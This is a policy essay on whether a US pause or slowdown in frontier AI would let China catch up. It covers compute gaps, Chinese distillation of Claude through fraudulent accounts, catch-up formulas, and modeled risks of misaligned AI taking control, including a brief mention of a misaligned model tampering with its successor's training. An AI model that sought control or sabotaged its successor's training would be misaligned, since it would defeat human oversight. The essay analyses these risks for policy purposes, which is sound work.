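In 2025 Scott Alexander used the compute gap to argue that safety rules would not make America lose the AI race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. Alexander thinks China has accepted this for now and plans to catch up in chipmaking, which it expects to take ten years. Meanwhile, he thinks, it aims to stay within a year or two of American models by smuggling chips and copying advances, and to win by using AI better in factories, robots and weapons. He expects China to solve its chip shortage "sometime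 in the 2030s".

The precise figure makes the plan look like stronger evidence than it is. Alexander says his account comes mostly from personal conversations, though he notes that two other analysts reached similar conclusions. He was also defending modest rules that he thought would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model. That would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. A pause would be a far larger sacrifice, and he does not argue that the United States could bear it.

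In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, the economist and blogger Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but not his conclusion. He doubts that China will be content to follow. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, says he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved huge sums of money quickly when it saw a strategic opportunity. China already leads in electric cars and solar panels. If Beijing changed its mind about AI, a plan built around ten years of patience would be a poor guide to when China would catch up.

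Krishnan also thinks the answer depends on several uncertainties, including how fast AI takes off and how soon China catches up. He thinks a six-month delay might be fine if America's advantage is durable, but that every month matters if AI improves itself rapidly and the race is close. He tried to map the possibilities by giving five uncertainties four settings each and asking Claude to weigh the 1,024 resulting combinations. He does not claim the result is accurate, but it shows why a conclusion that seems safe at one speed of progress can fail at another.

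### When China might take the lead

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming the economy and the balance of power. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper briefly mentions the possibility that China might overtake the United States, but in its detailed scenario China is still slightly behind on model quality and ahead in putting AI to use.

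Anthropic wrote these scenarios to win support for tighter controls, and it competes with the Chinese laboratories, so it has reasons to make the choice look stark. Both scenarios also assume that American companies keep going at full speed. Still, they suggest how much room each policy would leave for a pause. The United States could stop for a substantial time and still be ahead when it restarted if its lead were 12 to 24 months, but it could hardly stop at all if its lead were only a few months.

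The earliest dated projection of a Chinese lead comes from trend lines that scaling01 extended in July on the Artificial Analysis index. On those trends, Chinese models would pass American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot alone would pass Anthropic in February 2027. The November scores make the February date look very unlikely, since Moonshot's best open model was 19 points behind. The same method gave no crossover on Epoch's index, because the American line was rising faster. Since the result depends on which index is used, the method gives only weak support for either answer.

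Chip production is a slower-moving but firmer basis for a projection. If Huawei's output falls to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027 and that ratio then doubles every year, Huawei would reach 16% in 2030 and pass Nvidia in 2033. If the ratio grew by half each year instead, Huawei would catch up around 2037. Both cases require a sharp reversal, because the ratio is currently falling. China would also need some years of high production before its total stock of chips matched America's. But Huawei is not China's only source of chips, and Nvidia's sales are spread around the world. A country could also take the lead with fewer chips if it put most of them into one project. The 2030s are a reasonable guess for when China will match America in compute, but there are no good grounds for naming a specific year.

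### Why timelines decide the matter

If dangerous AI arrives by about 2030, the United States would probably build it first, because China's chipmakers would still be far behind even if they grew very rapidly. The main threats to that lead would be large sales of American chips to China, or Chinese copying of American AI that is good enough to make the chip gap matter less. By the late 2030s, China may well be level or ahead. Between those dates, the outcome depends on how fast China's chip industry improves, which is hard to predict.

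Several current forecasts fall at the early end. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without their intervention, but this is only one scenario's date. Anthropic expects transformative AI even earlier, by 2028, though transformative AI need not be dangerous in the sense used here.

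The best measurements of recent progress come from METR, which estimates the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models reached 27 hours on its newer and harder tasks, most of which involve software. The figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the time horizon would reach a month of full-time work by autumn 2027 and a year by autumn 2028. At half the pace, it would reach a year in the summer of 2030.

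An AI that succeeds half the time at programming tasks that would take a person a year is not necessarily dangerous, and trends like this can slow down. AI also does best on software tasks with checkable answers. But anyone who expects dangerous AI only in the late 2030s now has to explain what will delay it for a decade.

If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's trend, a six-month lead means that American models can handle tasks about three times as long as Chinese models can. The gap in capability can keep growing even if the lead in months stays the same or shrinks.

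The sooner dangerous AI can be built, the more likely it is that the United States would build it first without a pause. A long pause, however, would delay its arrival until China has more chips. If the United States stopped in 2027 and China needed until 2033 to build dangerous AI, Chinese chipmakers would have six years to expand. The compute gap would slow China a great deal at first but perhaps very little by the end. Estimates that hold the gap at its 2026 level therefore overstate how much time a pause would gain.

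### Whether a compute lead still protects

All of this assumes that compute is what keeps China behind. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, which gets more out of the same compute, has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

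His company's emphasis was different in May, when it wrote that most gains had historically come from using more compute. Both statements can be true, since the May one covers the longer history and the newer one covers the last few years. But the newer one makes limited access to chips seem like less of an obstacle. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could perform 10^26 operations in roughly three months at typical efficiency. A large Chinese company could plausibly assemble that many from its stockpile, smugglers and rented data centers abroad. If it knew what Anthropic knows, limited compute alone might not stop it from training a comparable model.

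Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the lead that a given compute advantage provides. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute could match today's best model in about fifteen months, which is within Alexander's range of one to two years. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the same advantage would provide a lead of only twelve months.

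Compute still matters a great deal for discovering better methods. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers test new ideas by running many experiments, most of which never become a released model. Anthropic likewise argued in May that a lead in compute grows into a lead in algorithms. As AI does more of the research, a country with more chips can also run more AI researchers. On this view, China's shortage of compute slows its own discoveries much more than it slows its use of discoveries made elsewhere.

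America's compute lead gives weaker protection than it seems to while American methods keep leaking to China, because ideas are much easier to move across a border than data centers. The lead would protect better if American companies guarded their methods more closely or stopped developing new ones. Chinese developers would then have to make their own discoveries with far fewer chips for experiments, at least until Chinese chipmakers caught up.

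## How long the United States could stop before China caught up

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The estimate is longer than the lead because the group thinks much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If Chinese developers depend less on American work than the group thinks, they would catch up sooner. Nobody can measure the catch-up time directly, because no leader in AI has ever stopped.

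### What Chinese developers take from American ones

Distillation is the best-documented form of diffusion. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

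The campaigns then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. It attributes 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, up from 3.4 million in the February disclosure, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, up from 150,000. Better detection may explain some of the increase. Outsiders can hardly check these figures, which come from a competitor that lobbies for tighter export controls, although OpenAI and Google have also complained of distillation.

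According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant to help build its training environments and study new model designs. An American pause would not end that help as long as existing models stayed in use.

The number of exchanges does not show how much capability the Chinese models gained. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on what the companies extracted. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a very small open model on worked solutions from American commercial models. The small model's score on grade-school math problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%, so nearly all the gain came from the reasoning. On a harder math test, the worked solutions raised the score to between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% from answers alone. A weak model can therefore learn a lot from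 a strong one on easy material and much less on hard material. But the experiment is little guide to how much a model would gain if it were already nearly as capable as the one it learns from, as the best Chinese models are.

Distillation also has a known weakness on long tasks. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that American companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and that copying the visible behavior of a model trained this way works badly on tasks with many steps. The copy may learn what the original does when all goes well, but not how it recovers from mistakes. This would help explain why Chinese models look closest to American ones on short tests and furthest behind on long, realistic work. The paper says the evidence is too recent to settle how far distillation can go.

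Ideas also spread without any access to a model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. DeepSeek, helped by knowing that the approach worked, released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

Chinese companies can also acquire knowledge by hiring people who have worked at American ones. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in 2025 to lead its AI research, and Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher, Yao Shunyu, its chief AI scientist later that year. In the best-known theft case, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets to benefit Chinese companies. His files described chips and data centers, not model weights. These cases show that hiring and theft are real channels, but not how much Chinese developers gain from them. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from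 being able to keep out a determined government.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument over dependence became public in July, a few days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale. The government also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

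Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers complained that the White House had offered no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

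Xia's joke is weaker than it sounds. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on June 9, which gave Moonshot about five weeks. That is very little time to train a large model from scratch, but a company can add another model's outputs in the last stages of training. Moonshot had also been collecting Claude's answers for months. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* notes that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude. That is only weak evidence of distillation, because the internet is full of text in which Claude gives its name.

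Anthropic's September figures make it likely that Moonshot trained on a great deal of Claude's output, but they are weaker evidence for the charge about Fable. The company says the campaigns it traced to particular Chinese laboratories targeted its Opus models, which are less capable than Fable. It also says that only one distillation case of any kind involved a model of Fable's class.

K3 is still more than a copy. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese laboratories have pioneered several techniques that American ones now rely on. DeepSeek published two influential methods in 2024. Multi-head latent attention reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and group relative policy optimization reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning. Developers who can invent such methods would keep making progress after an American halt. How much progress they would make can't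 be determined from K3, because nobody knows how good the model would have been without Claude.

### Would American pacing slow both countries?

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and less advanced algorithms to steal. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for the United States to slow down even without a treaty. *America First* suggests that American action alone might work nearly as well as global action, and much faster, but its evidence is mainly a few social media posts. The essay ends by calling for a measurement of how much of any new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones, which nobody has yet made.

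*What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* approvingly cites researcher Carl Shulman's doubts about a pause. Shulman agrees that a follower who copies the leader would slow down when the leader did, but he thinks the gap would still close and that most of the slowing would come early, when it matters less. The two countries would then reach the most dangerous stage closer together, and each would have less room to be careful.

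He is right that the gap would close if the United States stopped and China made any progress. But copying alone cannot take China past the American frontier, so China would have to rely increasingly on its own research as it got closer.

### Calculating the catch-up time

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, *d*, of whatever gap, *G*, remains. The follower's speed is therefore *a + dG*. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed, and the follower draws level after

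*catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d*

months, where *ln* is the natural logarithm and *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt.

The logarithm appears because the quantity *G + a/d* falls by the same percentage every month. The gap reaches zero when this quantity has fallen from its starting value to *a/d*. The starting value is *1 + dG/a* times *a/d*, so at a rate of *d* a month, the fall takes *ln(1 + dG/a)/d* months.

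In this example, capability is measured in months of American progress, so the United States advances by 1 each month before it halts, and a six-month lead is a gap of 6. If China has been keeping pace, its speed is also 1. If 0.2 of that speed comes from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion, diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month, and the formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months.

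| Months since the American halt | Remaining gap | Chinese speed | Share of speed from diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 33% |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | none |

If Chinese developers kept their old speed, they would catch up in six months. They take twelve months instead because they have less and less left to copy. By the end, they rely entirely on their own research and progress at a fifth of their old speed.

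The U.S. lead would shrink fastest in the early months of a pause. A six-month pause would take up half the time China needs to catch up but close more than two thirds of the gap. The United States would restart with a lead equal to less than two months of progress at its old pace. This is a drawback even of a pause that ends before China catches up, because the United States might want to stop again later, when its models were more dangerous.

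### Where the numbers come from

Gan calculated the 80% in this example by working out how much diffusion would reconcile two judgments from the AI Futures Project, a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, shortening the lead to four months raises the implied share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion to 94%, and lengthening it to eight months lowers the share to 58%. The share rises as the lead shortens because a follower that is only slightly behind would need 12 months to catch up only if it could make little progress alone.

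Citing the 80% as evidence that China needs a year to catch up would therefore be circular. The formula is more useful for calculating the catch-up time from a measured share. If someone made the measurement that *America First* calls for and found that half of Chinese progress came from American work, China would need about eight months to close a six-month lead.

The assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month is also a simplification. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which suggests that some copying happens very fast. If so, China might close part of the gap almost at once and catch up sooner. But if imitation works badly on long tasks, Chinese developers would have to close another part by themselves, which would lengthen the catch-up time.

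In a fuller version of Gan's model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. This version covers the takeoff period, which would take the United States 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months in both countries, and doing research twice as fast takes four times as much compute. In the main case, China's own research runs at 13% of the American pace when both countries are equally advanced, and diffusion supplies 81% of China's initial progress.

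The table shows what happens if China starts six months behind but depends less on diffusion. The paper gives the catch-up times. The last column follows from the paper's equations and shows how much later the world would reach the end of the takeoff period if the United States halted when that period began and never resumed.

| China's own research speed, compared with America's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Time gained by an open-ended pause |
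| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 30 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 19 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 13 months |
| 71% | none | 6.0 months | 6 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | none | 4.4 months | 2 months |

A follower with equal compute and no diffusion catches up in less than six months because it has more chips today than the leader had when making the same progress, so a unilateral halt gains almost no time. In the main case, a halt gains two and a half years. Only six months of that come from the American lead, and the other two years come from the slow pace of Chinese research without American help.

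The top row probably understates China's strength. Gan notes that China's own research in that row is only as much as 1.7% of America's compute could support, but most estimates put China's actual compute closer to a tenth of America's. If Chinese researchers used a tenth of the compute as productively as Americans would, they would work at about 32% of the American pace. China would then catch up in eight to nine months, and an open-ended pause would gain about 17 months.

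China might do less than that because it divides its chips among many companies and uses some to serve customers. But it might do more, since a Chinese government that saw a chance to take the lead could concentrate the country's chips in one project. Still, a year seems to fall in the upper half of the plausible range.

### A three-year stop

One result in *Agreements Have a Clock* makes a long pause seem much less risky. If the United States halts for 36 months while China keeps going, China takes the lead after 12 months. But the United States still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, at month 39.6, because after restarting it covers in 3.6 months what would have taken it 18.

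This depends above all on how fast China moves once it takes the lead. In the model, the leading country has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own research. China's research runs at only 13% of the American pace, so it would not finish until about month 48. At 27%, it would finish at about month 37 and win.

The result also requires American companies to keep adding chips throughout the pause. If their compute doubled every six months for three years, they would have 64 times as much as at the start and could do research eight times as fast. If they stopped adding chips during the pause, the restart would take the full 18 months and end at month 54, after China had finished. Investors might well be reluctant to pay for that many chips while companies were not allowed to train better models, although companies could still earn money by serving existing ones.

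Even if the Americans won, they would have gone through the most dangerous stage of development at five times the normal speed, and China would have held the lead for about two years before that. Gan points out that a temporary lead could be decisive if a country used it before either side finished. The result is therefore better evidence that China would be slow without American help than that a three-year stop would be safe.

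In the model's main case, the United States could also slow down without stopping and still keep its lead, as long as it put at least 0.86% of its compute into frontier research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it used only 0.5%, and put a quarter of its compute into safety research, China would overtake it after about 20 months. The threshold is this low because China's own research is so weak in the model. If China could make full use of a tenth of America's compute, the threshold would be about 5%. By the end of a slowdown to the threshold, China would need almost no time to catch up.

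### What security and export controls add

Better security could lengthen the catch-up time by reducing diffusion, and export controls could lengthen it by slowing China's own research. Gan estimates how much each would add to the 12-month catch-up time in his main case.

| Change at the start of the pause | Catch-up time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 12.0 months |
| Growth in China's research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
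| China's own research speed cut by a quarter | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

These are modest gains for large changes. Export controls help little at first because China's own research supplies only a fifth of its initial progress. Halving diffusion helps more, but the gain is limited because the last part of the catch-up hardly depends on diffusion. For small changes, the two policies are about equally useful, since a 10% cut in either diffusion or China's own research adds about 0.6 months to the time the United States could stop.

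All these figures assume that the gap is still the same when the pause begins. Improving security well before a pause would help much more than improving it once the pause had begun, because it would also widen the gap. In the simple version of the model, where both countries' own speeds are constant, halving diffusion while the United States kept going would eventually double both the gap and the catch-up time, which would reach 24 months. About half of the widening would happen in the first ten months.

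The model does not cover whether anyone could halve diffusion, and recent experience suggests it would be hard. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Technical defenses against distillation are at an early stage, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop distillation at all.

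Keeping a model private seems to work better against distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not released to the general public. But a private model's weights can still be stolen, and the company gives up the money it could have earned from a wider release.

Export controls may also reduce diffusion. Anthropic argues that a company needs many advanced chips to distill on a large scale, so a shortage limits copying as well as original research. This is plausible because a laboratory that collects millions of exchanges still has to train a large model on them.

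Poor security also weakens the case for racing. If China can steal the best American models soon after companies build them, faster American progress also helps China. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might end up with a larger lead in superhuman AI if it slowed down and used the time to secure its laboratories. This would require security to improve quickly enough to make up for the lead lost during the slowdown.

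## Estimates of how an American slowdown changes the risk of catastrophe

Several researchers have estimated how an American slowdown would change the risk of an AI catastrophe if China kept racing. Their figures rest on guesses that nobody can check yet about how dangerous advanced AI is and how quickly safety research could make it less so, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the figures themselves. In the most detailed model, some slowdowns cut the risk by more than half, and others leave the world worse off than a full-speed race would.

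### Four ways to slow American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules the government could impose on American companies, starting with the easiest to set up.

1. A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
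2. Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for building better models.
3. A limit on which models may do AI research, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A cap on risk. Outside assessors with the access of an employee would estimate the danger from each company's work over a coming period, and companies would have to stay below a set level, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

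The group sees the pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. During the pause, companies could not train frontier models, but they could stockpile data for later training and make existing models cheaper to run.

A minimum share for safety is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capability. The group would therefore make companies publish nearly all the code and results from that share. A company that used that share to build better models would pay for the work while its competitors benefited. Some of those competitors are Chinese, and the group is reluctant to extend the publishing rule to all AI research without an international deal.

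The limit on research models is a longer version of the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. It would slow companies a lot if AI were rapidly improving itself and very little otherwise, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object. It would also postpone the time when a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training.

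In principle the group likes the risk cap best, because it would reward anything that made a company's work safer, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaved or choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the cap is also the easiest of the four to corrupt. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked.

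### From 75% to 40%

To illustrate the cap's effect, the group supposes that at full speed the takeoff period would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans. The cap might lower that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

In the example, three frontier companies share the remaining risk, at roughly 1% each per month. Their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. If the cap stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, the monthly limit for each company would have to be nearer 0.6% to give the same total. The calculation also seems to count only American companies, so Chinese developers could add to the total. The group admits that 1% is an enormous risk to allow; by comparison, American aviation rules permit one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

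The level of the cap would depend on what China does. The group suggests starting the cap at the level of risk the United States could achieve by acting alone, matching China if it adopted similar rules, and loosening the cap if China sped up. The slowdown would then stay within the American lead. But the cap would be loosest in a close race, when companies on both sides would have the strongest reasons to cut corners.

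The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI fully automates coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about how much aggressive pacing would help today.

Lifland's estimates for the same group's *AI 2040* are less hopeful. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports them as chances of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, and the table below shows the corresponding risks of a takeover.

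| American policy | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Risk of takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% |
| Domestic regulation, with measures such as export controls | about 1.5 years | 55% |

On these figures, regulation gains half a year and lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, compared with 35 points in the August example. One likely reason is that Lifland gives medians across good and bad versions of each plan, while the example assumes a cap that works. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. His co-authors' estimates of the risk in a race run from 45% to 90%, a range much wider than the reduction he expects from regulation.

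The 45% comes from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025) sorted possible futures by how much political will there was for safety and how much time that would provide. He put the risk of takeover at 13% if the US government secured one to three years for safety work, 20% if a leading company used a lead of two to nine months for it, and 45% if only a small team inside a company worked on the problem with limited compute. The differences can't all be due to time, because a government or company willing to use its lead for safety would probably be more careful in other ways too.

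Charbel Raphael, who discussed these figures on the Alignment Forum, objected that the 13% estimate doesn't account for China. In a brief reply, Greenblatt suggested sabotaging Chinese AI companies, as Marsh's Plan B would. Charbel Raphael then asked Claude to redo the estimate and got about 27%, though a chatbot's guess is weak evidence here. The objection is a good one because, if China could catch up in about a year, the United States could not get three years simply by waiting.

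### How Gan models the risk

These estimates are all overall judgments. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates the risk from its components, which shows why one policy does better than another. He starts with his model of a single laboratory from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* and adds a follower that starts six months behind and never slows down, taken from his catch-up calculation. He does not name the two countries, but his figures for the lead are estimates for the United States and China.

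The two sources of danger in the single-laboratory case also apply here. *State hazard* comes from having a capable model in use and builds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model and builds up with each advance in capability. Knowledge from safety research reduces both.

*monthly risk = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)*

A year of safety research with 5% of American compute adds about one unit of knowledge, which cuts the risk at every later level of capability by 64%. Quadrupling the compute makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. China learns at half the usual American rate.

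Companies that slow down therefore know more when they reach each level, but they also spend more months there with a dangerous AI model in use. As in the single-laboratory model, rushing carries no penalty of its own, which favors a pause followed by a hurried restart.

Gan sets the risk from a full-speed American takeoff at 75%, the AI Futures Project's figure. He assigns three quarters of that risk to the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. He assumes safety research is productive enough that a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. He took the 40% from the AI Futures Project, which had given it as the effect of a risk cap rather than a pause.

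Gan's model assumes that a year's pause would greatly reduce the risk, so it cannot be used to confirm that claim. It can show how the benefit changes with the type of slowdown and with what China does. Its results come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts, as Gan stresses.

### Results with China racing

The table gives the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world during the takeoff period, broken down by whose AI causes it. The parts do not always add up to the total because of rounding.

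| American policy | Total risk | From American AI | From Chinese AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% |
| 12-month pause, all compute sold to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% |
| Full-speed research, 25% of compute for safety | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Limit on research models | 87% | 51% | 36% |
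| Risk cap | 97% | 49% | 47% |

The 12-month pause does best, mainly because American companies move the compute they had been using to build better models into safety research, raising its share of their compute from 5% to 55%. By Gan's formula, they then learn a little more than twice as fast as usual. If they sell all their compute to customers instead, they learn at half the usual rate, and the pause lowers the risk only from 80% to 71%. The AI Futures Project would enforce its simplest pause by having companies sell all their compute to customers, so in this model the version that is easiest to enforce gives up most of the benefit.

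American companies restart with twice the research capacity because compute keeps growing during the 12-month pause. The model's equations imply that they finish at about month 23, only five months later than at full speed.

Some of the reduction in risk requires no slowdown. If companies keep building models at full speed but shift compute from customers to safety, raising safety's share of compute to 25%, the risk falls to 57% and the American lead is as large as in a race. If they also cut research's share from 50% to 5%, the risk falls to 41%. The takeoff period then lasts about 33 months, and most of the remaining danger comes from Chinese AI, which gets closer to the frontier in that time.

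Holding China back would make the pause more effective, mainly by allowing it to last longer. If the United States halved diffusion, a 12-month pause would leave a risk of 25%, but the pause could last about 15 months before China caught up, which would leave 18%. Halving the growth of China's research capacity would bring the risk to 24% with the longest possible pause. If China joined a 12-month pause, the risk would fall only from 29% to 27%, though a mutual pause could last longer.

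### Why slowing down late can backfire

If the United States were the only country developing AI, the limit on research models would lower the American risk from 75% to 68%, and the risk cap would lower it to 65%. With China racing, both make the world less safe than a full-speed race does.

This happens because of when the policies slow development. At full speed, American companies cross the most dangerous half of the capability scale in about three months, and Gan assumes that the danger from both countries ends when the American companies finish. A risk cap hardly slows them early on, when the monthly risk is low, but it adds many months to the last stretch, when highly capable models are in use. China meanwhile catches up and enters the same stretch with less safety knowledge and no cap. The limit on research models has a similar effect, because it slows progress most when new models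 would speed up research most. Fixed shares of compute spread the delay over the whole takeoff period, so more of it comes while the models are less dangerous.

The AI Futures Project reaches the opposite conclusion. It prefers a well-run risk cap to fixed compute shares because the cap would slow companies late. It thinks that is when going too fast is most dangerous, and when extra time is most valuable because highly capable AI can help with alignment. In Gan's main case, a month of safety research adds as much knowledge at the start of the takeoff period as at the end, and taking steps faster adds no extra danger. Including either AI's help with alignment or the added danger of speed would make late slowdowns look better.

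Gan's cap is also cruder than the group's, which would loosen if China sped up and would reward safer designs. Gan's stays at the same level whatever China does, and companies can meet it only by slowing down and shifting compute to safety. The 97% is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of a rigid cap with a rival close behind than about the danger of a flexible one. The group also concedes that extra time at lower capability might be better if American companies can't prevent theft and distillation.

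Late slowing is a particular problem for proposals to wait for clearer evidence of danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggested in 2026 that the government define thresholds for risky automated research in advance. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move compute from that research to customers and safety. This avoids a slowdown that may turn out to be unnecessary. But if companies crossed the threshold only near the end of the takeoff period, the delay would come when it does the most harm in Gan's model. IFP also wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious countries, and a slowdown that let China catch up would not meet that standard.

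### If finishing first does not end the danger

The results so far depend on the assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff period ends the danger from both countries. Gan suggests the winner might do this through a "defensive intervention", which would require AI that can safely stop the other country's program and a government willing to use it.

He also ran the model assuming that each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes. The last three rows of this table use that assumption.

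| What happens after the first country finishes | Full-speed race | 12-month U.S. pause with safety research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger from both countries ends | 80% | 29% |
| China continues, learning about safety at half the American rate | 99% | 94% |
| China continues, learning at the usual American rate | 94% | 62% |
| China continues at half the rate but also adopts half of American safety progress | 94% | 47% |

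The benefit of the pause shrinks from 51 percentage points in the first row to 5 in the second, because American safety research protects only American AI and China still goes through the whole takeoff period with a weaker safety program. If China adopts half of what the Americans learn, the benefit is 47 points.

Whether finishing first ends the danger also affects how slowly the United States should go. To stay ahead until it finishes, it must put at least 0.85% of its compute into research, slightly less than the 0.86% that would keep it ahead indefinitely. At that pace, with 25% of compute for safety, the takeoff period lasts almost 47 months and China catches up just as it ends. The total risk is 67% under either assumption, because the two countries finish together. If finishing first ends the danger, this is much worse than the 41% from putting 5% into research, since nearly all the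 risk now comes from Chinese AI. If China's AI stays dangerous until China finishes, 67% is better than the 86% from a 5% research share, because China has had more time for its own safety research before reaching the most dangerous levels.

With safety research at its usual 5% of compute, the same minimum effort leaves a 72% risk if finishing first ends the danger. Raising the research share to 2.5% lowers the risk to 57%, because American companies finish sooner, leaving China less time to cause a catastrophe. If the United States had no rival, coordinated companies in the model would put only 0.06% of their compute into research and face a 6% risk. With China racing, they would lose the lead after about 14 months. All these thresholds depend on China's research being as weak as Gan assumes.

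### If AI is less dangerous or takeoff is slower

A slowdown can achieve less if the starting risk is lower. If a full-speed American takeoff carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race between the United States and China would carry a 28% risk. Even a perfect slowdown could then reduce the risk by only 28 percentage points, and any dangers from a Chinese lead would matter more by comparison.

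A longer takeoff period also makes a pause less effective. When Gan doubles the period from 18 to 36 months, a race carries an 87% risk, and the best American pause leaves a 49% risk, compared with 29% in the 18-month case. This is partly because China's weaker safety program has more time to fall behind. A takeoff of 36 months or more is quite possible. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but they give a 10% chance of a takeoff longer than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and 15.5 years in the slowest. IFP points out that even full automation of AI research might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate.

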